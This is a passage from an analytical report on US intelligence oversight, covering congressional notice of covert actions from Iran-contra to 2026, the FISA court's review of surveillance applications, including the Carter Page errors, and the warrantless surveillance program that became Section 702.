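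Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. Most of the committee regarded the mining as virtually an act of war and thought Casey should have given it far more emphasis. Daniel Patrick Moynihan announced on television that he was resigning as vice chairman, but returned after Casey apologized.

Some information had reached the committee, but its members had not grasped what it meant. Casey's funding was in doubt, so he had reason to say little. But the members and staff who heard him mention the mining could have asked about it. The 1980 act set no standard for how clearly an agency had to explain an operation, so both sides could claim to be right.

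Casey then agreed to send each finding with a "scope paper" describing the planned activities and their risks. He also promised to report politically sensitive new activities that fell under findings the president had already signed. In October 1984 a second Boland amendment cut off all support for the contras from the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "engaged in intelligence activities".

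### Iran-contra

The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, ran two secret operations without telling Congress. One raised money and weapons for the contras after Congress had cut off their funding. The other sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages held in the Middle East. The table, based on Snider's account, compares the main events with the law at the time.

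| Date | What happened | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 1984 | White House staff sought money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors | From October, no intelligence agency could spend money to support the contras |
| November 1985 | The CIA arranged a flight carrying antiaircraft missiles from Israel to Iran | A presidential finding before the CIA acted, and notice to Congress |
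| 5 December 1985 | Reagan signed a finding that approved the flight retroactively and told the CIA not to notify the committees | A finding before the operation, and "timely" notice if there was none in advance |
| 17 January 1986 | Reagan signed a finding for future sales and again ordered the CIA not to notify the committees until he said so | Advance notice to the committees or the Gang of Eight, or "timely" notice with reasons |
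| 3 November 1986 | A Lebanese publication revealed the arms sales | The committees had received no notice for almost ten months |

The December finding existed only because the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the flight afterwards and insisted on presidential approval. Reagan ordered that the finding be kept from the committees because he feared that members would object and that a leak would endanger the release of more hostages. He did not use the Gang of Eight procedure, which had been written for this kind of concern.

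The committees had grounds for suspicion. In 1985 and 1986 they required updates on the CIA's contra operations every two weeks and sent staff to Central America. They knew the contras were getting military supplies from somewhere, and repeatedly asked whether the United States was responsible. Administration officials said it was not.

Some of the CIA officers who briefed the committees knew about the White House's supply operation. They tried to learn as little about it as possible, and one later compared their position to a "giant nutcracker". When members questioned them directly, some gave answers that a court later found false or misleading. More frequent briefings did not help, because the officers had reason to hide what they knew.

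The arms sales also weakened Congress's control over money. Oliver North, the White House aide who ran both operations, diverted the Iranian profits to the contras. He testified that he and Casey had planned to use such profits to fund a permanent private organization that could carry out covert actions worldwide without involving Congress. Casey had died by then, and investigators could not confirm North's account. Such an organization would not have needed money from Congress, so the committees could not have used their strongest power, control of funding, to restrain it.

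### What the 1991 act closed and left open

The joint congressional investigation reviewed 300,000 documents and questioned more than 500 witnesses. In a report that Conner quotes in *Intelligence Oversight*, the majority blamed "the failure of individuals to observe the law", not deficiencies in the law. Conner therefore sees the 1991 act as writing established reporting requirements into statute rather than repairing a broken system.

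After the Iran-Contra scandal broke, the Justice Department argued that the president's constitutional powers gave him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report a covert action. By that argument, a president could wait ten months and still claim that his notice was timely.

The 1991 act banned retroactive findings and required every finding to be in writing. No finding can authorize a violation of the Constitution or US law. The Congressional Research Service (2019) explains that a finding must identify every government agency that will take a significant part and say whether outside parties will be used. The committees must also be told of significant changes and failures. These rules closed the gaps that the White House had exploited by acting before it sought approval and by working through private brokers.

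The committees had also wanted notice within 48 hours in every case. The Reagan and Bush administrations refused, and the dispute lasted almost four years. The final law kept the phrase "in a timely fashion", and the lawmakers' accompanying report interpreted it as "within a few days". President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* notes that Congress generally takes "timely" to mean two days and that presidents have sometimes waited longer.

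The act's definition of covert action, the first in law, excludes traditional diplomatic and military activity. In 1994 the US ambassador to Croatia was asked whether Washington would object to Iranian arms crossing the country on their way to Bosnia, despite a United Nations embargo. He answered that he had "no instructions", and the shipments increased. The House committee called his response traditional diplomacy. The Senate committee rejected that description but could not agree on whether the response was a covert action.

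The Gang of Eight procedure also survived. Its defenders say it protects dangerous operations and that the eight leaders can still object to the president or try to cut off funding. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, dismissed colleagues' claims of helplessness as "nuts" and said he had once persuaded President George W. Bush to change a policy. Jane Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained in 2006, after briefings on warrantless wiretapping, that members could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Hoekstra's example shows that a leader can influence the president, but it does not address Harman's objection that eight people without staff may miss problems.

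A 2010 law tightened the procedure by requiring the president to give written reasons for limiting notice. Within 180 days, the president must also either give all committee members access to the finding or explain to them why access should remain limited. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how well presidents had complied with the earlier rules. It also described how agencies often brief only the "Gang of Four", the senior members of the two committees, although no statute appears to provide for this.

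### Programs that Congress cut or changed

The CIA's operation in Angola was the first covert action that Congress ended by cutting off funds. In 1975 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee learned through a Hughes-Ryan notice that the CIA was helping two groups in the country's civil war. Senator Dick Clark learned on a trip to Africa that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of them. After more hearings and press reports, he proposed banning the aid, and the ban became law on 9 February 1976. The notice mattered because it gave Clark enough information to investigate further. Congress repealed the ban in 1985, and US aid resumed.

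The permanent committees have usually sought changes to covert actions rather than bans. In 1983 the Senate committee refused to keep funding the contras until Reagan signed a new finding with clearer aims. In 1988 it voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw a finding on removing Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, because the operation might lead to Noriega's death. The administration then promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to assassinate him. President George H. W. Bush later abandoned that promise, and the committee said it had never meant to require such warnings.

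After a coup against Noriega failed in October 1989, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, blamed the Senate Intelligence Committee's objections and funding cuts for limiting American help. The committee's chairman, David Boren, said the administration had received all the money and authority it had asked for. The officers who led the coup had refused the CIA's help, so the committee probably had little effect on the outcome.

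Members of Congress have also pushed for more covert action. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson, who sat on an appropriations subcommittee but not on the intelligence committee, added $40 million for Afghan rebels. Most of it was for antiaircraft guns that the CIA at first said the rebels did not need. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich inserted $18 million for a secret program to change the Iranian government's behavior. The plan leaked within weeks, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter it.

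Snider concludes that most administrations back down when a committee remains opposed after discussion. He says this has not happened often, but often enough that presidents have to take the possibility seriously. He had been the Senate committee's general counsel, so he knew the process well but had a stake in its reputation. The examples support a modest version of his claim, since the committees could delay or reshape operations that the White House disclosed, but had little effect on those it hid.

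### Why members give intelligence little time

Zegart and Julie Quinn attribute the low hearing counts described earlier to members' need to win reelection. Few voters follow intelligence, and members cannot boast about secret work. The people who do care are scattered across the country, whereas farmers are concentrated in districts whose representatives have good reason to learn about agriculture. Zegart found that only seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors over twenty years were groups concerned with foreign policy. The House committee conceded in its 1996 report that serving on it probably did nothing for members' districts.

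Prominent senators have also become less likely to serve on the intelligence committee. In 1987, 73 percent of its members held top leadership posts in the Senate, compared with 33 percent in 2007. Term limits made matters worse by removing members as they gained experience. Defenders of the limits usually say they stop members from growing too close to the agencies, but Zegart points out that Congress has not applied this reasoning to the armed services committees. She thinks members accepted the limits because they could move on to committees more useful to their constituents.

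In *Eyes on Spies*, Zegart extends the argument to Congress as an institution. She holds that parties and personalities matter less than the limits Congress has placed on its own oversight powers. For example, the intelligence committees do not control intelligence spending, since giving them that control would take power from the appropriations committees.

The Lugar Center's *House Committee on Intelligence (Permanent Select)* listed 24 hearings under Adam Schiff's chairmanship by March 2020. The center's page on the Senate committee listed 94 under Mark Warner by April 2024 and classed none of them as investigative. The totals may cover periods of different lengths, and so many sessions are secret that outsiders have to guess what some were about.

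Covert action may be an exception to Congress's general lack of interest in intelligence oversight. Snider found that it interested members more than any other part of their intelligence work, because deciding whether to interfere in another country calls for political judgment rather than technical knowledge. Electoral incentives therefore explain the neglect of budgets and surveillance systems better than they explain the fights over Nicaragua.

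The political scientist Loch Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, argues that a scandal or intelligence failure shocks Congress into a burst of investigation and reform, after which attention fades until the next shock. The history of notice fits this pattern well. Hughes-Ryan followed the revelations about Chile, Casey's promises followed the harbor mining, and the 1991 act followed Iran-contra. Johnson's account is compatible with Zegart's, because a public scandal is one of the few times when voters reward members for working on intelligence.

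In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a joint committee or a single committee in each chamber with power over both authorization and appropriations. Congress adopted neither. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chairman and a former chairman of the House committee, told senators in 2007 that Congress was still not doing its job. Snider notes that the commission never fully explained its verdict and suspects that partisan conflict was the main reason for it.

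### Senator Wyden's question

On 12 March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified at a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions, or hundreds of millions, of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. "It does not?" Wyden asked. "Not wittingly," Clapper answered, adding that the agency might collect some inadvertently.

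The answer was false. The NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under secret orders from the FISA court. Wyden knew this from classified briefings. He had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance, and afterwards his staff gave the office a chance to correct the answer. Clapper's general counsel, Robert Litt, later wrote that within days he had told Wyden's staff Clapper recognized the mistake but could not correct it publicly because the program was classified.

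Wyden could not lawfully correct it in public either. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but Senate rules forbid senators to reveal classified information on their own authority, and the Senate can expel a member who does. The committee could have voted to seek publication, but most of its members supported the program. In 2011 Wyden had warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was.

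The public learned of the program on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. On 21 June he wrote to the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" and that he had not thought of the phone records program. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first suggests that he evaded the question deliberately and the second that he forgot about the program. The Justice Department never charged him.

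Clapper's answer misled the public more than the committee, because an agency had already told the committee about the program. At least one member understood what he had been told, but he could not use public pressure to change the program and lacked the votes to change it in secret.

### Notice and party politics since 2025

Recent disputes have been about whether the administration informs one party in Congress before the other. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Republican congressional leaders knew beforehand, but Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, did not, and he complained that Congress should be told before such strikes. The White House said it had made courtesy calls to leaders of both parties. In October the administration briefed only Republican senators on its strikes against boats it said were carrying drugs. Mark Warner,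 vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the exclusion of Democrats "indefensible and dangerous".

Both operations were military and openly acknowledged, so the rules on covert action findings did not apply. The operations are still relevant to those rules because the Gang of Eight procedure depends on a president confiding in four leaders of the opposing party.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*) and will be able to set the committees' agendas in the new Congress. They are preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the intelligence agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Himes told Reuters there was evidence that analysts were hesitant to write about subjects they thought might be controversial.

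## The FISA court and individual wiretap applications

Unlike the intelligence committees, which cannot veto an operation, the FISA court can block surveillance before it begins. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years, and one is on duty in Washington each week. The court handles few individual cases. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), individual orders for wiretaps and searches covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, including 49 U.S. persons.

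### From the agent to the judge

An application usually starts with an FBI agent who suspects that someone is working for a foreign government or terrorist group. The agent gathers the facts and, under rules called the Woods procedures, keeps a file with a document to support each factual statement in the application. The rules are named after Michael Woods, the FBI lawyer who drafted them in 2001. FBI policy requires every statement to be "scrupulously accurate".

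Under the Woods procedures, an agent who uses a fact from an informant has to show only that the application correctly reports what the informant told the FBI. The agent does not need a second source to confirm it. The supporting file documents what the agent included, so a reviewer who reads it may never learn what the agent left out.

A lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence turns the agent's facts into an application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application's main contents include the target's identity or description, a sworn statement of the facts, the information sought, the length of the surveillance and the minimization rules. A senior official, normally the FBI director if the target is a U.S. person, certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods could not reasonably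 obtain it. The attorney general or a senior deputy must then approve the application.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the next steps in letters to Congress. The government normally submits a nearly final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, telephones the Justice Department with questions and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add facts, ask for less, request a hearing, drop the application or file it unchanged.

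To approve a wiretap, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or about to use, each phone line, account or place the government wants to monitor. The government does not have to show that the target uses the phone for spying or terrorism. A wiretap in an ordinary criminal case requires probable cause that someone has committed or will commit a crime.

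A FISA court judge often decides an application without a hearing. If there is one, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends with a witness from the agency, and nobody represents the target. The judge can shorten the surveillance or require the government to report on its progress. An order against a U.S. person lasts up to 90 days, and the government must file a new application to renew it. The judge who hears the renewal can read the staff's earlier analysis and the previous judge's notes.

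The government can appeal a refusal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. A target cannot appeal, because the government tells targets about the surveillance only if it wants to use the results against them in a legal proceeding. Even then, if the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security, the trial judge reviews the application in private. ODNI counted six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information.

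### The "rubber stamp" charge

Between 1979 and 2012 the government made 33,900 requests to the FISA court, and the judges denied eleven. Critics often cite this 99.97 percent approval rate as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, objected that the official statistics covered only final applications, and so missed the drafts that the government had changed or dropped after hearing from the court. When the court began counting changes, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters between July and September 2013.

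The table shows how much the result depends on what is counted. The 1979–2012 figures come from Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, and the full-year 2013 figures come from Lawfare, a website on national security law. The 2024 figures combine three categories reported by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Both sets of 2025 figures come from the Justice Department (2026).

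| Period | Basis of the count | Requests | Changed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2012 | Final applications | 33,900 | Not given | 11 |
| 2013 | Final wiretap applications | 1,588 | 34 | 0 |
| July–September 2013 | All matters, including changes to drafts | Not given | 24.4% | Not given |
| 2024 | Wiretaps and searches, including drafts | 307 | 64 | 15 in part |
| 2025 | Final wiretap applications | 250 | 8 | 0 |
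| 2025 | Wiretaps and searches, including drafts | 257 | 82 | 15 in part, 3 in full |

On the broader count, the court changed or refused about 26 percent of requests in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with Walton's, because the Administrative Office counts changes to the orders the government proposed but leaves out cases in which the government only added facts in response to the court's questions.

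In the one refusal from 2025 that is public, the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that foreign powers or their agents were using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor (ODNI 2025). The government filed 254 final applications for wiretaps and searches that year, and the Justice Department's count shows no refusals among them. The broader count includes three more applications, so the three requests that the court refused in full probably never reached the final stage.

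The broader figures are also inconclusive. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor quoted by CIO Australia, called the 24.4 percent figure "practically useless" without knowing what the court had asked the government to change. The Administrative Office now defines a substantive change to an order, giving examples such as shortening the surveillance, adding a reporting requirement and correcting the description of a target. But it does not publish how many changes were of each kind, and some matter much more to the target than others.

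Texas Public Radio (2013) suggested that Walton's letters could also support the opposite charge, that the court works "hand in glove" with government lawyers. Walton had written that the court's staff might meet those lawyers two or three times a week in some periods and once or twice a month in others. Frequent meetings are weak evidence of collusion, because no opposing party challenges an application and the staff's main way to test it is to question government lawyers.

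### What approval rates can show

Clarke argues that the approval rate alone is almost no evidence of how strict the court is. Government lawyers have little reason to file an application that will fail, because applications take time to prepare and weak ones embarrass them before judges they will meet again. After thousands of cases, the lawyers know what the court accepts, and the judges usually signal their view before the final filing. If the judges became stricter, the government would file fewer or better applications, and the approval rate would stay close to 100 percent.

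Clarke supports this argument with figures from other proceedings in which judges hear only one side. From 1968 to 2012, judges approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps. In one year they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the owner. He also predicted that an occasional opponent in the FISA court would not change the approval rate. Congress created the amicus role in 2015, and the court still approved every final wiretap application in 2025.

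His comparison with criminal wiretaps has a weakness, which he mentions in a footnote. Prosecutors usually present what they record at trial, where the defendant can challenge the warrant. This gives police and prosecutors a reason to be careful, which FISA applicants mostly lack. The high approval rate for criminal wiretaps therefore shows that one-sided proceedings lead to high approval rates, but not that FISA applicants screen their cases as well as police and prosecutors do.

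If Clarke is right, the approval rate is not evidence for or against the court. His argument also assumes that the people who screen applications know the facts. Justice Department lawyers can hold back a case that looks weak, but if an agent gives them a false or incomplete account, a weak case can look strong to them and then to the judge, as has happened in the court's worst failures.

### The errors disclosed in 2000

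In the 1990s the Justice Department kept intelligence investigations partly separate from criminal ones, so that prosecutors could not use FISA to avoid the stricter rules for criminal wiretaps. The FISA court relied on this separation, known as "the wall", and wrote it into many of its orders.

In September 2000 the government admitted to errors in about 75 applications connected with major terrorist attacks. According to an opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002), the FBI director had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation, and agents' sworn statements had concealed improper sharing of information with criminal investigators and prosecutors and omitted an earlier relationship between the FBI and a target.

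The judges held a special meeting that November and barred one FBI agent from submitting sworn statements to the court. In March 2001 the government reported similar errors in another group of applications. The FBI had described separate intelligence and criminal squads, with a screen between them, but all the agents belonged to one squad and a single supervisor did the screening. The FBI adopted the Woods procedures the next month.

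The court had approved these applications and learned of the errors from the government. In May 2002, after more than a year of internal investigations, the court still had no explanation of how the errors occurred. It cited this history when it limited prosecutors' role in FISA cases. The government appealed two orders that applied the limits, and the Court of Review struck the limits down in November 2002.

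### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy, and the FBI suspected him of helping Russia interfere in the election. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) reconstructs the case from more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 people.

In August 2016 government lawyers told the FBI team that it did not have enough evidence for a wiretap on Page, which is the kind of screening Clarke describes. On 19 September the team received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Two days later the FBI told the Justice Department that it was ready to apply. The court approved the application in October and three renewals in 2017, allowing about eleven months of surveillance. A different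 judge considered each application.

The inspector general found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all of them in the renewals and added ten more, for a total of seventeen. Page had been an approved contact of the CIA from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI used those dealings as evidence against him without mentioning that he had reported them. A Justice Department lawyer had asked whether Page had a relationship with the CIA, and an FBI agent replied that it was "dated" and outside the period that mattered.

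The FBI also wrote that Steele's earlier reports had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to the agent who handled him, only some had been corroborated and none had been used in a criminal case. Steele had reported that Page was acting as a go-between with Russia for Paul Manafort, the campaign's manager. The FBI left out Page's statement to an informant that he had "literally never met" Manafort.

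Before the last renewal, in June 2017, an FBI supervisor asked again whether Page had been a CIA source. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the CIA to say Page was "not a source" and forwarded it to the supervisor. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement and received probation. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

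More senior officials than usual had read the first application, but they all worked from the same incomplete facts. Still, after Stuart Evans, a Justice Department official, kept asking about Steele's possible bias, the lawyers told the court in a footnote that the man who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign. Another error should have been easy to find. The FBI wrote that Steele said he had shared his election research only with the FBI and his client, but a document in the Woods file showed that he had also given it to the State Department.

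Eight days after the inspector general's report came out, the FISA court's presiding judge ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate (Collyer, 2019, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry of the same name lists the case as still open.

In January 2020 the court disclosed that the Justice Department now believed the evidence had been too weak, by the time of the last two applications if not earlier, to establish probable cause that Page was a Russian agent. The department took no position on the first two applications. Four judges had approved the surveillance without discovering the problems. The inspector general found them only after the surveillance had ended, using internal records that the judges had never seen.

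### The audit of 29 other applications

The Page investigation was unusual because it concerned a presidential campaign, so the inspector general next looked at routine cases. His auditors chose 29 applications to monitor U.S. persons, filed by eight FBI field offices between October 2014 and September 2019. They compared each application with its Woods file.

Gordon (2020) reported that the auditors found problems with all 29 applications. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained errors or poorly supported statements, with an average of about 20 each. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* noted that the inspector general recommended a full inventory of Woods files and that the FBI accepted his findings.

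The auditors had not judged whether the errors mattered. The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed the same 29 applications and announced in the summer of 2020 that they had found only two material errors, neither of which undermined probable cause. By the time of the inspector general's final audit, in September 2021, the government had reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material. The auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures in the 29 applications. Across the FBI, Woods files were missing or incomplete for 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

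The Justice Department concluded that most of the errors were minor and that all 29 orders had a sound basis. The inspector general replied that the Woods procedures are meant to catch important errors before the court acts, and that agents who neglect the procedures for minor facts may also neglect them for important ones.

Both sides have a point, but the count of four is probably too low. The Justice Department was judging applications that its own lawyers had prepared, and the audit relied mainly on the Woods files, which seldom show what an agent left out. Omissions were much of the problem in the Page case. But auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment rather than at random, so the results cannot establish an error rate for FISA applications as a whole.

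### Rules to make applications more accurate

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, ordered more than 40 changes in December 2019. Agents had to complete new forms asking about facts that might weaken their case and about the reliability of their informants. The court barred officials under investigation for their FISA work from preparing applications while the investigation continued. The Justice Department planned to increase its oversight positions by 50 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*, although the pandemic had suspended its visits to check applications for accuracy. The department also introduced reviews that can find errors the Woods procedures miss, by searching the FBI's case files for important facts left out of an application.

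In April 2024 Congress wrote several protections into law. Every application must now be certified as accurate and complete, and must include any information known to the applicant that might help clear the target. Officials who use political research or press reports must disclose the source and corroborate the information. The same judge must generally hear each request to continue monitoring a U.S. person. Government employees who deliberately mislead the court face mandatory discipline, which can include dismissal.

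The new rules address many of the failures in the Page case. A judge who hears every renewal is more likely to notice that months of surveillance have produced little. But the judge still depends on an agent to report the facts, including those that weaken the application. The threat of punishment works only if someone later compares the application with the FBI's records.

The published statistics count changes to orders rather than false statements, so they are weak evidence of whether applications have become more accurate. The court's rate of changes and refusals was higher in 2025, possibly because judges became stricter, applications became worse, or the FBI requested more unusual kinds of surveillance. A new audit of a random sample of recent applications, using the complete case files, would be much better evidence.

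### An outside lawyer for the court

If an application raises a new or important legal question, the court must appoint an amicus from a list of approved experts unless it finds that this would not be appropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. The Administrative Office counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, and the court never found an appointment inappropriate that year.

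An amicus took part in the case in which the court refused to approve the classified technique in January 2025. That outcome is encouraging, though the judges might have reached it without the amicus. The case involved a question of law, which an outside lawyer can argue without access to everything the FBI knows.

No amicus took part in the Page applications, which raised mainly factual questions. An amicus might have pressed the government on Steele's reliability, as Evans did, but would probably not have discovered Page's relationship with the CIA, because the FBI had kept it even from the lawyer who wrote the application. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to strengthen the amicus's role in politically sensitive cases and give amici more access to information, but the bill never became law.

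The 2024 law also widened the role of the amicus by requiring the court to appoint one when it reviews a yearly certification under Section 702, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay.

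## The FISA court and surveillance programs

The surveillance programs that the FISA court oversees reach far more people than its individual orders do. Under Section 702, intelligence agencies monitored about 349,800 foreigners in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Section 702 grew out of a program that the president had begun without the court's approval.

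### The program that bypassed the court

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not within its existing powers. In October, President George W. Bush signed a secret authorization, which he renewed about every 45 days. It let the NSA intercept communications into and out of the United States without a court order if the agency had a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Under the same program, the NSA collected bulk records of who had contacted whom by phone or over the Internet, although the government did not acknowledge this for years.

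The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five federal agencies, describes how the program got around FISA. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions supporting it. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's constitutional power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Yoo's supervisor did not know about the program, and Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of it.

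Until January 2006, only two FISA court judges knew of the program, the successive presiding judges Royce Lamberth and Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. In Congress, the four senior members of the intelligence committees received the first briefing on 25 October 2001. The NSA counted about 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007, but only 17 took place before the *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. Hayden recalled that nobody at the briefings had suggested stopping it.

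The first effective challenge came from inside the Justice Department. After Yoo left in 2003, two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read his opinions and concluded that parts of the program had no legal basis. They persuaded James Comey, the deputy attorney general, who took over Ashcroft's duties when Ashcroft was hospitalized in March 2004. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the next authorization to Ashcroft in intensive care. According to Comey, Ashcroft described his legal objections and told them that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's.

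A few hours before the hospital visit, Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials had briefed the Gang of Eight about the dispute without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later testified that the congressional leaders' consensus was to continue the program. Three of the Democrats present (Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle) denied there had been one. The inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders, so their report does not resolve the disagreement.

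Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, wrote one by hand at 1:30 in the morning. On 17 March, Bush agreed to change some of the disputed activities and end others. The threat of resignations led to these changes after neither Congress nor the court had changed the program in two and a half years. But the officials could threaten to resign over the program only because the White House had finally let more than one of the department's legal advisers examine it.

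### What the inspectors general concluded

In 2008, Congress ordered the inspectors general to review the program. They interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Ashcroft, Card, Tenet and Cheney's counsel, David Addington, declined or did not respond. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer for the initial legal review. He found that the White House's secrecy had undermined the department's ability to do its job and had needlessly endangered its relationship with the FISA court. He also thought the government should have begun moving the program under FISA earlier.

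The program had internal checks. The NSA's lawyers and inspector general monitored it, and the inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. Each renewal also required a new assessment of the terrorist threat, but this was a weak check. The CIA analysts who wrote the first assessments did not know what they were for, and the director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph that a senior White House official had originally supplied. The people who wrote later assessments called them "scary memos" and understood that the president would probably renew the program if they described a threat.

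Officials disagreed about how useful the program was. Hayden called it successful and said it would almost certainly have located two of the September 2001 hijackers. The Justice Department's inspector general found that it had helped some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Most of the leads had no connection to terrorism. The CIA had not routinely recorded whether the program's reports contributed to successful operations, so its inspector general could not determine how useful the program had been.

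The public received only a short version of the findings in July 2009. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2015) later published a partly declassified version of the full report. In January 2016, after a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, the office released more of its own volume, the *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

### From presidential orders to court orders

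Records declassified since 2013 show that the program came under the FISA court in three stages. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of Internet records, which Bush had halted during the March dispute. In May 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of phone records, which continued until 2015. In January 2007 a judge approved the interception of international calls and emails, and Bush let his last authorization expire on 1 February.

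The arrangement for calls and emails broke down that spring, when another FISA court judge read the law more strictly. The administration asked Congress to change the law, and Congress passed a temporary measure in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008. The inspectors general pointed out that the 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of his program that he acknowledged.

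### How the court approves a program

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (18 March 2025) shows how the yearly approval works. On 17 January, the Justice Department asked the court to renew three certifications. According to the PCLOB staff, the government's certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The request came with three kinds of procedures and sworn statements from the heads of the agencies.

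| Procedures | Agencies | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | NSA, FBI | The target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and an NSA analyst must explain in writing why that person is likely to have relevant intelligence |
| Querying | NSA, FBI, CIA, National Counterterrorism Center | A search of the collected data must usually be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence |
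| Minimization | The same four | Limits apply to keeping and sharing information about Americans; the FBI, for example, must generally delete data that nobody has reviewed within five years of the certification's expiry |

The court appointed two amici on 21 January and had 60 days from the filing to rule. It first checked that each certification contained the statements and signatures the law requires, then compared the procedures with the statute. The targeting rules, for example, must be reasonably designed to target only people abroad and to avoid intentionally collecting messages the government knows are between people in the United States.

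The judge next applied the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court holds that collecting foreign intelligence under Section 702 does not require a warrant, but it must still decide whether the program is reasonable. To do so, it weighs the intrusion on Americans whose messages the agencies collect against the government's need for the intelligence. The judge also considered how well the agencies had followed the existing rules, since procedures protect people only if staff follow them.

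If the court finds a defect, the government must either correct it within 30 days or stop the surveillance, if it has begun, and not start it otherwise. In this case the court approved all three certifications. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence can then order communications companies to help collect the data.

After it approves surveillance, the court depends on the government to notice and report violations. The Justice Department reviews the agencies' targeting decisions and many of their searches, and it sends the court individual notices and quarterly reports. The judge can then demand more information about a violation. The FBI, for example, disclosed that a coding error in a November 2020 software update had delayed the deletion of about 72 million records collected under Section 702 or individual FISA orders.

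### The phone-record alert list

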